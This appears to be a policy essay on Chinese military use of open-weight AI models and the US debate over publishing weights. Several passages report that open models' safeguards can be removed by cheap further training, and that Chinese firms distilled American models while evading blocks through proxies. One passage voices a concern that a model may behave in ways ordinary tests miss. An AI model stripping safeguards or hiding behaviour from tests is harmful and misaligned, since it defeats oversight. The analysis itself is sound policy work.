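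Some of this literature is unreliable on basic facts. Cheung and Lau's summary calls V3 the "more compact" model, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and both have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either model takes up 671 gigabytes, far too much for a drone. The academy's experts may have been thinking of the much smaller models DeepSeek published alongside R1. Another paper gives DeepSeek's size as one-eighth of GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published. Errors like these suggest that some of the PLA's writing on DeepSeek, for and against, comes from people who have read about the models more than they have run them. Cheung and Lau call the PLA's adoption "nascent".

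### The charge against the company

In an interview Reuters published on 23 June 2025, an anonymous senior State Department official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. NDTV carried the Reuters text as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said this help went "above and beyond open-source access" to the models. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the purchasing records of the PLA and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the purchasing data.

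Haver had published the figure of 150 six days earlier, for the same set of buyers. The official was probably repeating Haver's count or using the same data, so the official's figure is not a second source. The figure also has little bearing on the accusation, because a military unit can name DeepSeek in a tender without telling the company, just as it can specify Linux without involving its developers.

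The alleged services to research institutions would be relevant because a company that installs or adapts a model for a PLA institute knows whom it is helping. But the official named no institute, contract or date. The next day, a State Department spokesperson gave Voice of America a longer list of allegations, according to Turkistan Press' *It was reported that DeepSeek supports China's military and espionage activities* (2025), a second-hand and openly partisan account. Besides the purchasing records, the spokesperson cited Chinese media praise for DeepSeek's contributions to military units, joint AI research with institutions tied to the military, and DeepSeek researchers' links to universities under US sanctions. Joint research would show contact between the company and those institutions, though the subject might be harmless. Many Chinese technology companies could have similar media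 praise and university links.

The U.S. government may have better evidence that it can't publish. When Reuters asked in October, the State Department repeated the accusation almost word for word and added no details. For now, the claim that DeepSeek knowingly helps the Chinese military rests on the word of American officials.

The House committees' most direct evidence of contact between a developer and the PLA concerns Zhipu. They reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understand the bureau's work to include intercepting signals, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement based on credible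 information that lacks enough corroboration for a firmer one. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The annex on Zhipu in the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee is less than a page long and is followed by a classified annex. The visits are a reason to question Zhipu but have no bearing on DeepSeek.

### Zhang Xiaogang's sentence

The ministry answered the American charge on 26 June 2025, three days after Reuters published it. When a reporter raised the Reuters article at the monthly press conference, the spokesman, Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, replied, "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side." China Daily, a state newspaper, called this a "brief rebuttal" (Jiang Chenglong, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

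The quotation is China Daily's English, and it could sound more or less firm depending on whether the translator chose "object to" or "deny". China's Ministry of National Defense issued its own bilingual text of a longer answer from the same press conference, about NATO's interest in Asia, and Xinhua's website carried it that afternoon.

By calling the accusation slander, Zhang implied that it was false, but he didn't say which part. He was responding to a report that DeepSeek was aiding the military and intelligence services, so he was probably rejecting the claim about the company. He did not deny in that sentence that PLA units run downloaded models, and doing so would have contradicted the Central Theatre Command. He didn't address contractors either. His denial was also weaker than Wu Qian's in the Dong Jun case, when Wu called a specific story "sheer fabrication".

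Zhang's short answer is defensible. An anonymous official had made a serious accusation without producing documents, and a spokesman has no duty to rebut such an accusation point by point. Zhang speaks for the military and may not have known what a private company in Hangzhou had agreed to do for a research institute. But his answer is of little use as evidence, because a ministry could well have given it whether the accusation was true or false.

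Zhang could also have argued, more convincingly, that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, armies included, and that a name in a tender therefore proves nothing about the company. Other officials had been preparing this argument for months. On 10 February 2025 the foreign ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about DeepSeek by saying that China advocated open-source AI and opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). In March the national legislature's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, praised DeepSeek's "open-source approach" as a contribution of "Chinese wisdom to the world", Reuters reported. The argument would have answered the 150 references, but it would also have meant talking about which models the PLA uses, and Zhang may have preferred to avoid the subject.

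The foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters in June. The foreign ministry's transcript of its briefing the day after the article, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2025* (2025), contains no question about DeepSeek. In October, the defence ministry did not reply when Reuters asked about military uses of AI, and neither did DeepSeek or Norinco. The ministry had not replied about ChatBIT the year before either. This time Reuters had tenders and patents to ask about, so the ministry could have disputed particular documents. It also had less to gain from a general complaint about smears.

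IANS quoted no Chinese response to the House committees' November 2026 report. Its story appeared the morning after the report's release in Washington, too early to tell whether the ministry would respond.

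## The American debate over releasing model weights

Americans had been arguing for more than a year about whether companies should publish their models' weights when ChatBIT made the news in November 2024 and gave both sides a concrete example. Pomfret and Pang noted that President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 acknowledged that open models benefit innovation but also carry "substantial security risks", such as the removal of a model's safeguards.

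### The case for restriction

Cheung blamed what the Jamestown study called a "trust-based approach", in which Meta published Llama and relied on licence terms that researchers linked to the PLA ignored. Cheung wanted stronger oversight but did not specify its form or call for a ban on open models. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that ChatBIT showed the need for the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands" (Meyer, 2024, *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*). The bill would have given the Commerce Department clear authority to control exports of AI systems. McCaul's committee approved it in May 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

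The other argument for restriction is that nobody can take published weights back. Khawam (2026) gives an example in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. It could not have withdrawn the models this way if it had published their weights. Khawam still sees a use for export controls after publication, but only at "the right chokepoints".

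### The case for release

William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the two countries' best AI scientists work together so much. His argument is more about knowledge than weights, since a government could in principle stop a company from publishing weights while scientists continued to exchange ideas. If Chinese researchers know enough to build good models themselves, the United States gains little by withholding the weights.

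Meta made much the same point in a statement that Meyer quotes. It called the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, saying that China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. DeepSeek's release of V3 the next month and R1 in January 2025 supported the claim about open models.

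Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, predicted that one open standard for AI models would spread through the world's technology, manufacturing and finance. He suggested that the standard would be China's if the United States blundered. Meyer compares such a standard to Android, the phone software that many manufacturers build on.

Meta's two arguments fit together awkwardly. A model that becomes the world standard is one that the PLA can download too, so Clegg was in effect accepting some military use by rivals in exchange for influence. That may be worthwhile if the rivals gain little and the influence is real. Meta had some evidence that rivals gained little, because ChatBIT was a small model with modest test scores. It had much less evidence of influence, because an institute that runs Llama on its own computers depends on Meta only for the next version.

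Pentagon spokesman John Supple told Reuters that the department recognised both benefits and drawbacks in open-source models and would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

### Llama for American forces

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced it was making Llama available to US government agencies, including defence agencies, and to their contractors. Lockheed Martin was using Llama to generate code and analyse data, and Oracle was adapting it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

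Meyer doubts that Meta was reacting to the news about ChatBIT, since it could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days, but the timing was still awkward. Llama's licence ruled out military use, and Meta was now using its right as the model's owner to make an exception for US forces. The exception changed who had permission to use Llama but did not affect Chinese military researchers' access to the weights, which they already had. Scale AI's work on operations also resembled what ChatBIT's developers hoped to do later.

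### Federal policy from 2024 to 2025

The Commerce Department had studied the question before ChatBIT became news, because Biden's order required it to. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, found too little evidence to justify restricting the open models then available, but did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and prepare to act if one appeared.

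In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its first export controls on model weights, in a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted weights that a developer had published.

Even without that exemption, the rule would have missed ChatBIT by a wide margin. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model as

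C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training data. For the first 13-billion-parameter Llama, trained on a trillion fragments, C comes to about 7.8 × 10²². The threshold was roughly 1,300 times higher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Norinco's researchers used was still more than 100 times below it. Officials had aimed the rule at future systems, and a threshold low enough to catch ChatBIT's base model would have caught a great many ordinary commercial ones.

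In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which left developers to decide whether to release their models' weights. The plan encouraged open-weight models, partly on the grounds that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Clegg had made a similar argument the previous November.

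### How DeepSeek changed the question

Before DeepSeek, the main worry in Washington was that China would obtain American model weights. The release of R1 added the worry that Americans would come to rely on Chinese ones. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China recommended limits on exporting AI models to China and a ban on federal agencies and contractors buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. The committee also complained that DeepSeek collected Americans' data and sent it to China, which is a fair objection to the company's online service but doesn't apply to downloaded copies of its models.

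By 2026 most of the activity concerned Chinese models:

- In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
- In October, the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies. John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, welcomed the order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Moolenaar's own No Adversarial AI Act, which had not passed, would extend the ban to all AI models from countries that the government classes as foreign adversaries.
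- In November, the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage such use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

Analysts' views had shifted too. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Williams (2026) is concerned that the United States bet on having the most advanced models and may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish theirs.

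If that description is right, what Clegg warned about has largely happened, even though Meta had given Llama away for years. Publishing American models was not enough to keep them the standard, and price and quality seem to have mattered more.

### The House committees' findings

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the fullest official account of American use of Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026, in the joint report that also listed PLA requests for DeepSeek. They spent seven months on the report and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash (a food delivery platform) and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

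The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without the buyers knowing where the model came from. Companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees conceded that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. Reuters reported that in October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so its ranking probably overstates the Chinese share of American use.

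In their foreword, the two Republican chairmen compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The comparison works for the cost of replacing something once many products contain it, but less well for control. A supplier of network equipment can stop sending parts and updates. DeepSeek can refuse to publish its next model, but neither it nor Beijing can switch off a copy that an American company has already downloaded. For the same reason, Meta couldn't stop the PLA from using its models.

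The chairmen's concerns about future versions are more persuasive. They reported that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also warned that a Chinese model might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. This could also be true of a downloaded copy.

The report makes twelve recommendations. The chairmen want a national initiative to build American open-weight models, and they asked President Trump to give the developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use the resulting models. They would require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a standard for tracing where a model came from. They would bar federal contractors from using Chinese models on government work and operators of critical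 infrastructure from using them for sensitive functions. They would also have the government test Chinese models systematically.

None of the five headings in the recommendations is about limiting the release of American weights. The select committee publicly noted the ChatBIT story in 2024, and its 2025 report called for export limits on models. By late 2026 its chairman was asking for more American open-weight models.

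The committees' own evidence complicates that request. The committees reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, and that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An equally capable American open model would carry the same risk, and attackers in any country could download it.

Business groups have resisted measures that would cut companies off from open models. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve this access, arguing that open models lower costs across many industries.

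### The American alternatives

Meta, whose releases started the dispute, no longer publishes the weights of its strongest model. In October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes as a partial return to openness. But Meta had recently launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping proprietary. Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

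Muse Spark Open still offers the Chinese military far more than Llama 13B did. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, about 63 times as many as Llama 13B, of which it uses 42 billion for each word fragment. Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so they would also fit on the sixteen Nvidia processors that a PLA laboratory asked for in May 2025. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of its open release and judged that it met the company's own risk thresholds. Someone with the weights could try to remove those safeguards through further training, as they could with a Chinese model.

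Other American companies publish weights too. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post lists Nvidia's Nemotron, the startup Thinking Machines' Inkling, and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than Muse Spark Open, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Reuters still judged that the United States had lagged behind China in open-weight models. The House committees published their complaint about price and performance five weeks after Muse Spark Open came out, so they apparently did not think Meta had closed the gap.

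### The distillation advisory and China's reply

While Congress debated open weights, the administration accused Chinese companies of copying closed models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to distill models in "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

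On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of word fragments from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They said DeepSeek had used the material to train V3 and R1. According to the agencies, the companies hid their identities behind resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

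They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the scale, the evasion and the breach of terms of use. They also called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The quantities they gave aren't enough to establish that. Developers train large models on trillions of fragments, so a few billion would be around a thousandth of the total. But Chinese and American researchers have both shown that a small set of well-chosen answers can improve a model's reasoning far more than the size of the set suggests. Distillation could have been very important to R1, but it cannot have replaced the original training.

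China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded the next day by calling on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, and said China's AI came from technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Mao did not address the allegations against particular companies or the account of proxies and shared subscriptions, and the companies had not publicly rebutted them either. The Next Web also notes a weakness in the American position, since distillation is not obviously illegal and American laboratories face lawsuits for training on other people's work without a licence.

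### Would closing the weights keep the PLA out?

The case for restriction depends on the claim that the PLA would have less capable AI if American companies stopped publishing weights. That claim is very hard to defend in 2026 for models like the one behind ChatBIT. The military buyer that sought comments on a software project in May named four Chinese model families and no American one. A ban on new American releases would not affect those models or the copies of Llama already in China.

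Supporters of restriction could point to the PLA laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B", probably a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. If so, American weights helped a military user through a Chinese company. But the laboratory also asked for a Qwen model, so it had a domestic substitute.

Keeping a model's weights closed reduces access to the model but does not end it. PLA Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5's answers to train a Chinese model for its internal networks, without access to OpenAI's weights. This method is worse for the user than downloading the weights, because the developer may notice and close the account, and the new model learns only from the answers it receives.

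The inference is much stronger for the most advanced models. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best system, the PLA could use a closed network to run a model that no Chinese company could yet supply. It is uncertain how long the advantage of keeping weights secret lasts, and in some fields it may be short. The House committees cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's open model could build cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

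If the three agencies are right about distillation, Chinese open models owe part of their quality to American closed ones, and the PLA benefits when it downloads them. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute made a related argument to the select committee in April, testifying that shortages of capital, talent and chips increasingly force China to compete by illegitimate means (Mahmood, 2026). On this view, policing access to closed models would do more to slow the PLA than withholding the weights of models comparable to Llama. But policing access would be difficult. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the administration's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and four months later the agencies described companies that automatically switched routes when blocked.
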